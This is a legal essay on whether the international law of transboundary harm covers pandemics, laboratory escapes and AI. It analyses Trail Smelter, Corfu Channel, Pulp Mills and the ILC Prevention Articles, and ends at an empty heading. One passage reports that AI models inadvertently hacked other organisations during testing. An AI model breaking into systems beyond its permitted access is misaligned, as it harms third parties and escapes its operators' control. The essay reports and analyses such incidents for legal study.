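# Objections to extending the law of transboundary harm to catastrophic technologies

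## The duty to prevent transboundary harm and the proposal to extend it

Transboundary harm is damage that an activity in one state causes to people, property or the environment in another. International law requires each state to take care that activities on its territory, or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control, do not cause significant transboundary harm. Lawyers call this obligation the no-harm rule or the transboundary harm doctrine, and often trace it to the Roman law maxim *sic utere tuo ut alienum non laedas* ("use your own property so as not to injure someone else's"). It took shape in disputes over smoke, rivers and a mined sea channel, and since the 1970s environmental lawyers have used it most. Some scholars now want to apply it to pandemics, engineered pathogens, nuclear risk and advanced AI, where the damage could be far greater and the danger may be impossible to measure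 beforehand.

Whether the doctrine can support the proposed extension depends on details that its one-sentence version leaves out: what a government has to know, how serious the harm must be, who has to prove it, and what follows if the government took reasonable care and the harm happened anyway.

### How a rule comes to bind states

There is no world legislature, so a state's obligations come mostly from treaties and custom. A treaty binds only the states that have joined it. Dupuy, Le Moli and Viñuales (2018), in *Customary International Law and the Environment*, point out that the United States has not joined several important environmental treaties, and that no treaty sets binding principles for environmental law as a whole. Customary international law covers what the treaties miss. It is unwritten and binds states generally, including those that have signed no treaties.

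Under the textbook test, anyone who asserts a customary rule must show state practice, meaning what states do and say, and *opinio juris*, those states' belief that the law requires it. Practice based only on habit or courtesy does not count. Dupuy and colleagues think this test is too simple as an account of how custom forms. They add express or tacit consent, and observe that a rule often becomes established because governments decide that contesting it has become too politically damaging. Usually nobody can date the change, and a court or a conference announces it afterwards. In theory a state that objects persistently can stay outside a new rule, but Dupuy and colleagues find that this has not worked in practice. Several major shipping states resisted the exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea whose resources belong to the coastal state, but it still became custom.

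Treaties can also contribute to customary law. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states, accepted that a treaty provision may grow into a customary rule. The provision must be of a kind that can create a general norm, and participation in the treaty must be wide and representative, including the states whose interests are specially affected. But lawyers can cite the same treaty either as practice in favour of a general rule or as proof that states had to write the rule down because no general one existed.

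Dupuy and colleagues bluntly criticise environmental lawyers who pile up treaties, recommendations and opinions to convince themselves that a rule they favour is already binding. They also hold that texts drafted by experts in a personal capacity cannot establish customary law, however influential those texts become. This creates a difficulty for the duty to prevent transboundary harm, because its fullest written statement comes from the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists who sit as individuals.

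### Responsibility for a wrong, liability for a harm

A state bears *responsibility* when conduct attributable to it breaches a primary rule, meaning a rule about what states must do. It must then stop the breach and make reparation. *Liability*, in the narrower sense, arises from the harm itself, even if the activity was lawful and everyone took due care. Roberto Ago, who led the Commission's work on responsibility in the 1960s and 1970s, argued, with nuclear and space activities in mind, that liability needed its own rules.

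Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, describes how the International Law Commission separated prevention from compensation. He was its special rapporteur, or lead drafter, on liability from 1997 to 2006. The Commission had worked on responsibility since 1955, and in 1978 it opened a project on harm from acts that international law does not prohibit. The drafters soon disagreed about what should follow if a state neglected its precautions. Robert Quentin-Baxter, the first rapporteur, proposed that neglect alone should give the neighbours no right of action. His successor, Julio Barbosa, dropped that wording but would still have allowed redress only after the neglect had caused harm. In 1992 the Commission put compensation aside to finish prevention first. It issued the articles on prevention in 2001 and principles on sharing the losses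 in 2006.

The duty to prevent transboundary harm is still confused with liability without fault. In the International Law Commission's 2001 text, the duty concerns conduct. Under the official commentary, a state that fails in this duty may incur responsibility, although the risky activity itself remains lawful. CCDCOE's *Transboundary harm*, a wiki entry from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, nevertheless treats the whole doctrine as liability without fault. An earlier Commission draft, which placed prevention "outside the field of State responsibility", may have encouraged that reading. A claimant under either rule has to prove harm and cause, but the duty of conduct also requires proof that the government fell short of reasonable care. The extension is meant to make governments regulate before anything goes wrong, so it needs the duty of conduct.

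### Trail Smelter

A private Canadian company ran a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, in a gorge of the Columbia River about seven miles from the American border. It added two 409-foot stacks, in 1925 and 1927, and increased output. By 1930 the plant was releasing 300 to 350 tons of sulphur a day into a valley where the surface wind generally blew towards Washington State. A farmer named J. H. Stroh made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that it was doing damage, and settled with a number of farmers until a local association barred its members from settling alone. A joint commission of the two countries assessed the damage through the start of 1932 at $350,000. In a 1935 convention, Canada agreed to pay that sum, and the two governments referred the rest of the dispute to a three-member tribunal.

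The UN's Reports of International Arbitral Awards print the tribunal's two awards together as *Trail smelter case* (UNRIAA, 1952). In 1938 the tribunal found that fumes had damaged land in Washington since 1932; the indemnity was $78,000, according to the legal database InforMEA. In 1941 it found no proven damage after October 1937 and turned to the smelter's future operation. It held that no state has the right to use its territory, or permit others to use it, so as to cause "injury by fumes" in the territory of another, provided the case is "of serious consequence" and the claimant establishes the injury by "clear and convincing evidence". It held Canada responsible in international law for the smelter's conduct, whether or not the smelter was private, and said Canada had a duty to see that it complied. The tribunal then imposed permanent controls on the plant, drawing on a study of how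 gas moved through the valley.

Lawyers quote the Trail Smelter award's sentence on fumes as the origin of the whole doctrine, but the award is weak independent evidence of what states in general believed the law to be. The tribunal knew of no international decision on air or water pollution. It took guidance from US Supreme Court cases between American states, because the convention had told it to consider American law. It took the requirement of clear and convincing evidence from one of those cases, about sewage in New York Bay. Canada had already accepted responsibility for the damage when it signed the convention, and it did not contest the general principle.

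Proponents of a wide duty can still rely on the general principle the tribunal adopted, which is not limited to smoke. The tribunal took it from the American jurist Clyde Eagleton, who wrote that a state must at all times protect other states against "injurious acts by individuals from within its jurisdiction", and said that international decisions since the *Alabama* case rested on the same principle. But the tribunal then said that the real difficulty is deciding what counts as an injurious act, and gave the example of a Swiss case about a shooting range near a cantonal border. The Swiss Federal Court first closed the range and later let it reopen with better protection. The court thought the neighbouring canton's demand that all danger be abolished went too far.

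### Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946 four British warships were heading north through the channel between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu when the destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine in Albanian waters. A second destroyer, *Volage*, hit another while towing *Saumarez*. Britain put the toll at 44 dead and 42 injured. Three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 moored German-type mines there.

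In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice never learned who had laid the mines. Britain hardly pressed its claim that Albania had laid them, and its evidence against two Yugoslav ships fell short of the certainty required for so grave a charge. Britain's remaining argument was that Albania must have known about the minelaying, whoever was responsible.

The Court held that a state's control over its territory does not by itself show that it knew, or ought to have known, of an unlawful act there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But because a victim state usually cannot investigate inside another state's borders, the Court allowed Britain to rely on inference and circumstantial evidence, as long as they left no room for reasonable doubt.

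The Court inferred that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel and had fired towards passing British cruisers that May. When it learned of the minefield, it protested against the British sweep but said nothing against whoever had mined its waters. Naval experts estimated that the laying had taken two to two and a half hours, with the nearest mine 500 metres from the shore. On a moonless night in January 1949, they ran a blacked-out motor ship past an Albanian lookout point, and observers there saw and heard it.

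That knowledge gave Albania a duty to notify shipping and to warn the approaching squadron. Even if the mines had been laid only the night before, the authorities had time to warn the ships, because Albanian lookouts had reported them almost two hours before the first explosion, but the authorities did nothing. The Court derived the duty from elementary considerations of humanity, from the freedom of maritime communication, and from the rule that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for acts "contrary to the rights of other States".

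That last clause is the broadest statement any international court has made on the subject, and it mentions neither pollution nor the environment. Its limits are often lost when it is quoted. Albania's counsel had conceded that Albania would be responsible if it had known of the mines in time to give a warning, so the parties argued about the facts and hardly at all about the duty. The clause covers only what a state "knowingly" allows. It also requires an act "contrary to the rights of other States", and those rights must come from another rule, in this case the right of ships to pass through an international strait. The Court also rejected Britain's plea of self-help for the November sweep and found that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty.

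### From Stockholm to Pulp Mills

After 1949 the doctrine grew as environmental law. In 1972 the UN conference on the human environment at Stockholm adopted a declaration whose Principle 21 has become the standard wording of the duty. It gives states a sovereign right to exploit their own resources under their own environmental policies, and a responsibility to ensure that activities within their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states or of areas that belong to no state, such as the high seas. The principle drops Corfu Channel's requirement of knowledge and Trail Smelter's requirement of serious harm, and it protects only the environment. Principle 2 of the 1992 Rio Declaration repeats it almost unchanged.

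Declarations are not binding. The duty became binding custom in 1996, when the International Court of Justice answered the UN General Assembly's question about whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In paragraph 29 of its advisory opinion, which is authoritative but is not a judgment between parties, the Court affirmed that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities under their jurisdiction and control "respect the environment" of their neighbours and of places that no state controls. It described this obligation as part of the body of international law "relating to the environment". The Commission's 2001 commentary cites the passage for the prevention of transboundary harm generally and omits those last four words. Advocates of the extension would like to omit them too, but critics will insist on them because they tie the obligation to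 environmental law.

Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay, decided by the same Court in 2010, joined the two lines of authority. Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised pulp mills on their shared river without proper notice and that the mills harmed the river. The Court traced the principle of prevention to the care that a state owes in its own territory, quoting Corfu Channel, and held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to keep activities there from significantly damaging the environment of another state. It also found that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment where a planned industrial activity may do significant harm across a border. The Court ruled that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties to inform and notify under the treaty governing the river, but that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution of the river.

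Pulp Mills recognised a customary duty of care and linked it to the broader wording of Corfu Channel. The Court reaffirmed the duty in its 2025 opinion on climate change. Both Pulp Mills and the 2025 opinion concerned harm to the environment.

### The Prevention Articles

The most detailed version of the duty is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). Four tests in Article 1 fix their scope:

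- International law does not prohibit the activity.
- Somebody plans it or carries it out in a state's territory, or otherwise under that state's jurisdiction or control. The articles call this the state of origin.
- It involves a risk of significant harm to another state.
- The harm would come through the activity's "physical consequences".

The Commission included the last test to keep the subject manageable. It wanted to exclude harm caused by monetary, socio-economic and similar policies, and its commentary requires a physical link between the activity and its effects abroad. A weapons depot qualifies because its contents might explode by accident, not because somebody might fire the weapons in a war.

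Article 2 defines its terms more broadly. Harm means harm to "persons, property or the environment", which is wider than Principle 21, and the two states need not share a border. "Significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial, which is a lower threshold than Trail Smelter's. The definition of risk is the most useful for addressing catastrophe, because it covers a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of lesser harm. The commentary links the low-probability case to ultrahazardous activities, whose danger rarely materialises but would be grave if it did.

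Under Article 3 the state of origin must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant transboundary harm, or at least minimise its risk. This is an obligation of due diligence, which governs the state's conduct and does not guarantee the result. Lawyers have argued over the standard since the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, when the United States claimed compensation for damage by Confederate warships fitted out in Britain during the American Civil War. The United States wanted diligence "proportioned to the magnitude of the subject", while Britain argued for the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic concerns. The tribunal leaned towards the American view and objected that the British one overlooked a neutral state's obligation to amend its own laws when they were too weak.

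The International Law Commission also asks for the care expected of "a good Government", meaning one with adequate laws and enough administration to monitor activities. A poor state may do less than a rich one, but poverty is not a complete excuse. The required care rises with the hazard and is much greater for ultrahazardous activities. Governments must also keep up with science and technology, so precautions acceptable in one decade may fall short in the next. If a private firm runs the activity, the state's task is to set up a regulatory framework and apply it. After the Sandoz chemical accident polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged a lack of due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry.

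The duty still depends on knowledge, though less strictly than in 1949. A state does not bear the risk of consequences that nobody could have foreseen. But under the commentary, the test is what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, and the state must keep finding out which activities on its soil are dangerous. Pemmaraju recounts that during the drafting, in 1989, Barbosa proposed to bind a state only if it knew, or had the means of knowing, about the activity. He later proposed to presume such knowledge unless there was evidence to the contrary. Developing countries objected. They had in mind the Bhopal gas disaster, which happened at an Indian plant that a multinational company controlled from the United States, and they did not want to answer for hazards that only the company understood.

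The remaining articles set out a procedure for fulfilling the duty. The state of origin must require prior authorisation for any activity the articles cover, including activities already under way (Article 6). It must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad (Article 7). If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, it must notify the states likely to be affected, give them the technical information, and wait up to six months for their response before deciding (Article 8). At the request of any of the states concerned, they consult in good faith on preventive measures (Article 9), weighing among other things the size of the risk, the importance of the activity to the state of origin and the cost of prevention (Article 10). A state that has not been notified but has reasonable grounds to believe it is at risk of such harm can demand the same treatment. During the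 consultations, it may ask the state of origin to introduce feasible precautions and, where appropriate, to suspend the activity for a reasonable period (Article 11).

Neighbouring states have no veto. If the talks fail, the state of origin may go ahead, but it must take its neighbours' interests into account, and they keep whatever rights they have.

The articles are not a treaty. The General Assembly only took note of them, and in July 2015 the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, a UN web page on the project, still listed no resulting treaty. The articles therefore bind states only where they record customary law. Pulp Mills is fairly good evidence of custom for the basic duty of care and for impact assessment. Custom is much harder to show for the six-month wait or for suspension on request, so an advocate who cites the articles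 as a whole as law claims more than the courts have confirmed.

### The argument for extending the duty

Miller argues in *Pandemic as Transboundary Harm* that the duty covers COVID-19 if regulatory failure in China caused the pandemic. Bryan Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have an international obligation to regulate catastrophic risk from AI, though they base this more on the precautionary principle and the right to life than on the Trail Smelter arbitration. Other scholars have applied the doctrine to cyber operations. A full case for extending the duty has to establish five things.

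1. **The duty is general.** Custom obliges states to prevent serious harm to others from activities on their territory, whatever the activity. The support comes from Eagleton's sentence in Trail Smelter and the "rights of other States" in Corfu Channel. Critics reply that state practice outside the environment is thin, and that proponents deduce the rule from broad principles because they cannot find it in what states do.

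2. **It covers these kinds of harm.** An infection that travellers carry abroad, or damage done by software, has to count in the way that drifting sulphur does. The Commission's reference to "persons, property" helps, and its insistence on physical consequences gets in the way, more for AI than for a virus. According to CCDCOE, the experts behind the Tallinn Manual, a restatement of international law for cyber operations, agreed that the harm from such an operation need not be physical. The objection is that the doctrine is about pollution and loses its shape once it leaves pollution behind.

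3. **No special treaty displaces it.** States have negotiated detailed agreements on disease outbreaks, biological weapons and nuclear safety. Critics invoke *lex specialis*, the principle that a more specific rule prevails over a general one or guides how to read it, and say that governments settled in those treaties how much they were willing to owe. The Court rejected a similar argument about the climate treaties in 2025.

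4. **Lawyers can apply it to rare and vast risks.** The Trail tribunal had years of readings from sulphur dioxide recorders, and the judges in Corfu Channel had a minefield on a chart. Nobody has a comparable record for an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over an AI system. The Commission's definition of risk includes improbable disasters, but critics doubt that a court could say how improbable is too improbable, trace the cause afterwards, or set a sum that any state could pay.

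5. **Courts and states may enforce it now.** This is a claim about *lex lata*, the law as it is. Critics regard it as *lex ferenda*, the law as someone would like it to be, and would leave the matter to new treaties. They add that few courts would have jurisdiction, and that countermeasures, the otherwise unlawful but non-forcible acts by which an injured state presses a wrongdoer to comply, could do more damage than the breach. A government that expects blame may also keep quiet about an outbreak.

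The objection from sovereignty and scientific freedom is directed at the Commission's balance in Articles 9 and 10 between a state's freedom to act and its neighbours' interest in safety, rather than at any single step in the argument. A smelter affects a few farmers downwind and one neighbouring government, but a pathogen laboratory or a large AI model could affect every state on earth. Each of those states could then claim information and consultation about research that the host country considers lawful and valuable.

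A failure at the first or second step would defeat the proposal, because no duty would apply to these technologies. Failing at the fifth step would do much less damage, because a state can owe a duty that no court has jurisdiction to enforce, and governments could still cite that duty in a protest or a treaty negotiation.

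## Harm by pollution and harm by other means

Critics argue that the doctrine of transboundary harm covers pollution and does not extend to pandemics or AI. In the disputes that produced the doctrine, a substance left one territory, moved through air or water and damaged another, and the critics treat those facts as part of the rule. Someone who catches a virus from an airline passenger has suffered harm that began abroad, and so has a company whose computers a foreign AI system has broken into, but on the critics' view both must rely on some other body of law.

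The objection relies on a phrase in Article 1 of the Prevention Articles and on six criteria that the legal scholar Sophie Capicchiano Young drew up in response to claims that China should pay for COVID-19.

### "Through their physical consequences"

The phrase "through their physical consequences" in Article 1 was already in a working group's draft that the International Law Commission published in 1996. That draft also included, in square brackets, a category of activities that carry no risk of transboundary harm but cause it anyway. The Commission later dropped the bracketed category and kept the phrase.

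The International Law Commission's commentary sets a stricter test than the Commission needed to exclude monetary and socio-economic policy. It requires "a connection of a very specific type", in which the activity itself has a physical quality and the consequences flow from that quality. The test therefore has three conditions: the activity has a physical quality, that quality produces a physical effect in another state, and the effect harms people, property or the environment there. A central bank that raises interest rates may ruin borrowers abroad, but its action does not meet the first condition.

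Under the commentary, the Prevention Articles cover an accidental explosion at a weapons depot but not the use of the weapons in war. A laboratory that stores a dangerous engineered virus is in much the same position. An accidental escape results from the virus's infectiousness, a physical property of what the laboratory stores, whereas a terrorist who steals and releases the virus adds a decision of his own, as a belligerent does. A proponent of extending the law could answer that weak locks are also a feature of the laboratory, but the commentary offers no support for that argument. The Articles therefore fit laboratory accidents fairly well and bioterrorism badly, even though the two could do identical damage.

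AI is harder to fit. A data centre has physical qualities, such as the heat it gives off and the power it draws, but it breaks into a hospital's records in another country through the instructions it runs. If an intrusion opens the valves of a chemical plant and people die, the harm is clearly physical. Whether the activity that caused it has the required physical quality is still doubtful, because running software has a physical quality only in the sense that everything does. A lenient reading would cover any activity that ends in physical damage abroad, but the commentary's wording points to a stricter one. Neither reading covers an intrusion that only copies files.

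Proponents can fairly reply that the phrase limits the articles, not customary law. The Commission chose it to keep the project manageable, and nothing in the commentary presents it as a finding about what states believe the law to be. Within that physical limit, the articles were open to new technologies. The Commission refused to attach a list of covered activities, partly because fast-changing technology would soon make any list out of date, and it admitted that it could not forecast every future form of transboundary harm.

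The articles supply most of what makes the extension attractive, namely the preventive procedure and the broad definition of risk. An advocate who goes outside Article 1 to cover non-physical harm can no longer rely on the articles for either, and has to establish each from other evidence of custom. Much advocacy for the extension quotes the definition of risk but omits the scope clause two lines above it.

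### Capicchiano Young's six criteria

Capicchiano Young (2021), in *State Responsibility for COVID-19*, argues that it is simply incorrect to classify international contagion as transboundary harm. She was answering a wave of commentary from the spring of 2020, some of it by lawyers and some by politicians' allies, which held that China owed other countries compensation for failing to contain the virus and to give notice of it. Most of those writers took the doctrine's scope for granted. She went back to the treaties and cases and drew from them six criteria for an event of transboundary harm:

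1. Human activity caused it.
2. The activity had a physical consequence.
3. The effects crossed a border.
4. The harm was severe enough.
5. It arose from the use of property or territory.
6. It travelled through a natural resource that states share, such as the air or a river.

The first four are close to standard. Oscar Schachter, an American international lawyer, set out almost the same four in 1991 for transboundary environmental harm, and Xue Hanqin, later a judge of the International Court of Justice, adopted his structure in her 2003 book on transboundary damage. Each also has a counterpart in the first two Prevention Articles. Anyone who rejects them disagrees with the mainstream of the field, although Schachter claimed to describe only environmental harm.

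The language of the leading cases supports the fifth criterion. The Trail Smelter tribunal and the Court in Corfu Channel both referred to the use of territory, wording that reflects the *sic utere* maxim. In her notes, Capicchiano Young traces the maxim to *Tenant v. Goldwin*, a 1704 English case about a privy that leaked into a neighbour's cellar. Making the use of territory a separate test is her own idea. The Prevention Articles contain no such test and apply to whatever happens under a state's jurisdiction or control, including what its ships do at sea and what it does in outer space.

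The sixth condition, a shared resource, has much less support. Neither of the first two Prevention Articles mentions one. The nearest text is a set of 1978 principles from the UN Environment Programme, which the Commission quotes in its general commentary. Those principles dealt with natural resources shared by two or more states, so they give no reason to make sharing a condition of the duty everywhere else. The same commentary counts treaties on space objects among those that accept the principle of prevention, although a satellite that falls on a foreign town does its damage by hitting it rather than through a shared resource.

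Miller, who cites Capicchiano Young as an opponent, treats her six criteria as a somewhat more detailed version of his own elements: serious harm, causation and a remedy. The two lists differ more than he suggests, because nothing in his corresponds to her criterion of a shared resource. They disagree on that point about whether a pandemic can qualify at all.

The four cases below show where the criteria make a difference. The last is no longer hypothetical. *AI accountability*, published by the International Bar Association's IBA Global Insight in August 2026, reports that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI models had inadvertently hacked other organisations during testing. The AI column assumes a victim in another country. One of the answers is Capicchiano Young's own, since she concedes that a laboratory origin might satisfy the property criterion. The rest apply her wording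 to facts she was not considering.

| Criterion | What it rests on | Fallout from a reactor | Pathogen escaping a laboratory | Natural outbreak carried by travellers | AI system breaking into computers abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity | Schachter; Article 1 | Yes, running the reactor | Yes, the research | Only if a farm, market or similar activity set it off | Yes, running or testing the system |
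| Physical consequence | Schachter; Article 1 | Yes, radiation | Yes, infection | Yes, infection | Arguable if machinery breaks; no if it only copies data |
| Crossing a border | Schachter; Article 2 | Yes | Yes, in infected people | Yes, in infected people | Yes if harm abroad is enough; doubtful if a physical effect must cross |
| Severity | Schachter; Trail Smelter; Article 2 | Yes, in a bad accident | Yes, in an epidemic | Yes, in an epidemic | Depends on the target |
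| Use of property or territory | Wording of Trail Smelter and Corfu Channel; Capicchiano Young makes it a separate test | Yes | Perhaps, as she concedes | No, unless a farm or market set it off | Probably, if the system runs on computers there |
| Shared natural resource | Capicchiano Young's proposal | Yes, the air | No, if people carry it | No | No |

Reactor fallout meets every criterion, as expected of a test built from pollution cases. A laboratory escape, the case that matters most to people who worry about engineered pathogens, fails only the requirement of a shared resource, so the result depends on the criterion with the least authority.

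The distinction also produces odd results. If a bacterium leaks down a laboratory's drain into a shared river and sickens a town across the border, the town's government has a claim. It has no claim if the bacterium instead leaves the laboratory in a technician's lungs and sickens the town, even though the laboratory was equally careless and the illness is the same.

One might still want the criterion because wind and rivers carry harm without anybody's permission, whereas travellers cross a border because the receiving state lets them in, and that state could have tested them or turned them back. Similarly, a victim of harm by AI chose to connect its computers to a network and chose how to secure them. This difference is real, but it bears on how much of the damage the state of origin should answer for. Miller accounts for it by reducing compensation where the complaining state made its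 own losses worse, and he reads the Trail Smelter award as having done so because of the American farmers' poor methods. Reducing compensation fits the problem better than a rule that the state of origin owed no care.

Capicchiano Young's argument is strongest for natural outbreaks. Miller argues that it makes no difference whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory or from infected wildlife, because either way a regulatory failure in China caused it, in laboratory containment or in food safety. That reasoning works for a market selling live animals, which a government can license, inspect or close, but not for a villager who catches something from a bat, because the government had no activity to regulate. Much of the anger at China in 2020 was also about concealment and slow containment in the weeks after the first cases, and a government's response to a disease is not a hazardous activity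 in the sense of Article 1. *All Roads Lead to the Hague* (2021), an article in the *ELTE Law Journal*, defends the no-harm rule as an effective way to prevent harm from the pandemic and to adjudicate it, but that defence needs a wider duty than the one the Commission drafted.

### When people were the harm

Capicchiano Young's other argument concerns what happens to people when lawyers class their movement as harm. Lawyers have tried it before, with refugees.

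In 1939 Robert Jennings, a British lawyer who later became president of the International Court of Justice, wrote about the refugees then leaving Germany. He argued that a state may not use its powers at home to push unwanted people onto other countries, basing this on the *sic utere* maxim. The idea came back in the 1980s. Guy Goodwin-Gill used it in the 1983 edition of his textbook *The Refugee in International Law*, and in 1986 Luke Lee argued for a right to compensation for both refugees and the countries that gave them asylum. In 2006 Jennifer Peavey Joanis applied Trail Smelter to states that create refugees in "A Pyrrhic Victory", a chapter in a volume that Miller co-edited. By then the idea was fading. Capicchiano Young points out that the 2007 edition of Goodwin-Gill's textbook, written with Jane McAdam, leaves out both Jennings and the maxim.

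Treating a flow of refugees as transboundary harm puts the refugees in the place of the sulphur dioxide in the Trail Smelter case. The receiving state becomes the injured party, and the state of origin meets its duty by preventing the refugees from leaving. The lawyers who made this argument wanted to help the people fleeing, but the doctrine they chose protects states. Capicchiano Young concludes that classing contagion in the same way would put the position and treatment of the individual in international law at significant risk.

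If the law of transboundary harm covered contagion, a government would be responsible to every other state for infections its travellers carry. It would then have a strong reason to stop its residents from travelling, even the healthy ones. Other governments could also describe arriving passengers in legal terms as emissions.

Still, the argument applies more narrowly than she suggests. A proponent can say that the virus is the harm and the passenger is one of its victims. That reply was never available for refugees, because the receiving state complained of the people themselves. The argument also depends on the stage at which the duty applies. A duty to run high-containment laboratories properly applies before anyone is infected and requires nothing of travellers, whereas a duty to stop an outbreak from leaving the country means controlling people's bodies and movements. Her warning is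 a good reason not to extend the doctrine to the second duty, or at least to read human rights limits into it. It is a weak objection to a duty of laboratory safety, and it does not apply to AI, where no person carries the harm.

### Injury to health

Some critics would limit the doctrine to environmental damage, even when the harm physically crosses a border. Miller admits that lawyers have traditionally thought of the principle in terms of property and the environment, and that this would seem to exclude a pandemic that killed people and closed businesses without damaging land or ecosystems. He answers that injury to health counts in its own right and that, even if it did not, a modern understanding of the environment would include it.

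The first answer is better, and the Prevention Articles support it more directly than the cases he cites. Their definition of harm begins with harm to persons. In its commentary, the Commission lists human health first among the things that might suffer a real detrimental effect, ahead of industry, property, the environment and agriculture. Even under the 1978 principles on shared resources, states were to avoid effects that might endanger the health of another state's population.

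Miller also relies on *Pulp Mills*, where the Court referred to effects on "people, property and the environment" of other states. The phrase comes from a passage about what the two governments accepted on impact assessment, so it is weaker than a holding. His best case is *Missouri v. Illinois*, an American case decided in 1906. Missouri complained that Chicago was sending sewage down a new canal towards the Mississippi, and that typhoid deaths in St Louis had more than doubled since the canal opened. Illinois replied that the bacteria could have come from other towns and might not survive the journey. Experiments on their survival were inconclusive, and the Supreme Court found the case unproven. As Miller reads the judgment, nobody disputed that Illinois would have been responsible if Missouri had proved its case. The *Trail Smelter* tribunal relied on that line of cases, so a claim about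 infectious disease was among the doctrine's sources from the beginning.

*Missouri v. Illinois*, however, was a claim about disease in a river. The case shows that a pathogen can be the harmful agent and sickness the harm, but it does not address Capicchiano Young's point about the route the harm takes.

His second answer, that the environment now includes health, has some judicial support. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court said that the environment represents "the very health of human beings", and Miller cites research that found health provisions in more than 300 environmental treaties. But these sources concern harm to health caused by deteriorating air, water or climate. A virus that passes between two people in an airport lounge has not made anyone's environment worse in that sense. If "environment" is defined broadly enough to include it, the word no longer limits what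 the law covers, as critics will point out.

Miller treats the direct cost of death and illness as clearly recoverable, but says the law is unclear on what governments spent on lockdowns, vaccines and economic rescue. The Commission's requirement of a physical link may explain the difference, since illness follows from the infection itself, while a rescue package also follows from a finance ministry's choices.

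This helps much less with AI. A computer intrusion that shuts down a hospital's ventilators injures persons, so the kind of harm is no obstacle. But most intrusions damage data, and it is not clear that data count as "property" under the articles. The Commission explains the definition only by calling it "self-explanatory".

### Corfu Channel outside the environment

Miller's most ambitious claim is that the International Court of Justice has already applied the doctrine beyond environmental harm. He says the Court decided *Corfu Channel* on the basis of the doctrine, and he also finds it in two later judgments about armed force: *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), on American support for the Contra rebels, and *Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda* (2005).

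The two later cases add very little. In *Nicaragua* the United States was financing, training and supplying the rebels, so the Court applied the ban on the use of force and the principle of non-intervention, and did not need to ask what the United States had failed to prevent. Miller describes the Congo judgment as recognising that Uganda had a duty to stop rebels from using its territory as a base, but according to his footnote, the Court held that Uganda had breached those same two principles. He argues that these principles express central elements of the transboundary harm doctrine. One could as easily say that the two principles and the doctrine all grow out of territorial sovereignty and that none contains the others.

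Miller also undercuts the point himself later in the article, where he explains that a mere intrusion on sovereignty is not harm for the doctrine's purposes. He says that non-intervention deals with such intrusions, while the doctrine is a special rule for cases of damage. That division is sensible, and it puts *Nicaragua* under non-intervention.

Corfu Channel is a much better authority, since it concerns a state that let something happen on its territory and has nothing to do with pollution. Critics again reply, this time that Miller has combined two different rules.

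Under Corfu Channel, a claimant must show the government's knowledge and a violated right, but no particular amount of damage. Pulp Mills and the Prevention Articles require significant physical damage, or the risk of it, but no separate right. The extension combines the breadth of Corfu Channel, which covers any kind of act, with the lighter conditions of the environmental rules, which apply even if the activity was lawful and the government did not know.

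The law on harm by pollution may not be separate from the law on harm by other means, since there is evidence that they share an origin. The Trail Smelter principle and the Commission's account of due diligence both trace back to the *Alabama* case, which concerned warships, and the Court drew on Corfu Channel in Pulp Mills. This suggests that the standard of care carries over easily from one subject to another, and that both duties arise from control over territory.

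Pulp Mills does not show that the two duties have the same conditions. The Court derived an environmental duty from a broader idea about what a state allows on its territory, and gave that duty its own threshold of significant damage to another state's environment. It did not hold that the environmental conditions now govern everything a state allows on its territory. Corfu Channel, the case most often cited for extending the law of transboundary harm, is hardly a case of transboundary harm by Capicchiano Young's third criterion, because the mines exploded in Albania's own waters and nothing harmful left Albanian territory.

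The rejoinder therefore succeeds against the merged rule but not against either rule taken separately, and the two rules together cover many cases. A government that knows a group on its soil is preparing to release a pathogen in another country would struggle to defend itself under Corfu Channel, even though the Prevention Articles fit the case badly because they exclude deliberate use. A government that neglects its laboratories falls under the duty to prevent physical damage, whether or not it knew of the particular fault. Corfu Channel also gives some support to complaints about a concealed outbreak, because the Court held Albania responsible for failing to warn of a danger it knew about.

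Neither rule clearly covers the inadvertent AI intrusion. Nobody in government knew of it beforehand, so Corfu Channel does not apply. It broke no machinery, so it is doubtful that the duty to prevent physical damage applies. Even if a government had known and done nothing, a claimant relying on Corfu Channel would have to name the right that the intrusion violated, and states disagree about whether a break-in that damages nothing violates sovereignty.

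The International Law Commission is now working on the underlying question. It added due diligence to its programme of work in 2025 (*Due diligence in international law*, 2025) and appointed Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand barrister, as special rapporteur. In a lecture on Cambridge's LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, she asked whether the Court has allowed for a general customary duty not to harm other states' "rights and interests", or has kept due diligence as a standard attached to some other primary rule. The first reading would give Miller nearly everything he wants. Under the second, an advocate still has to find a primary rule about pathogens or software before asking whether a government took enough care.

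Ridings's first report, dated March 2026, left the matter unsettled. She acknowledges a lack of clarity, according to *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, Oyarzábal (2026) told fellow Commission members that July that the subject was among the most complex in contemporary international law. If the rapporteur treats the general duty as an open question, an advocate can hardly tell a government that the duty already binds it.

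### Harm beyond the neighbours

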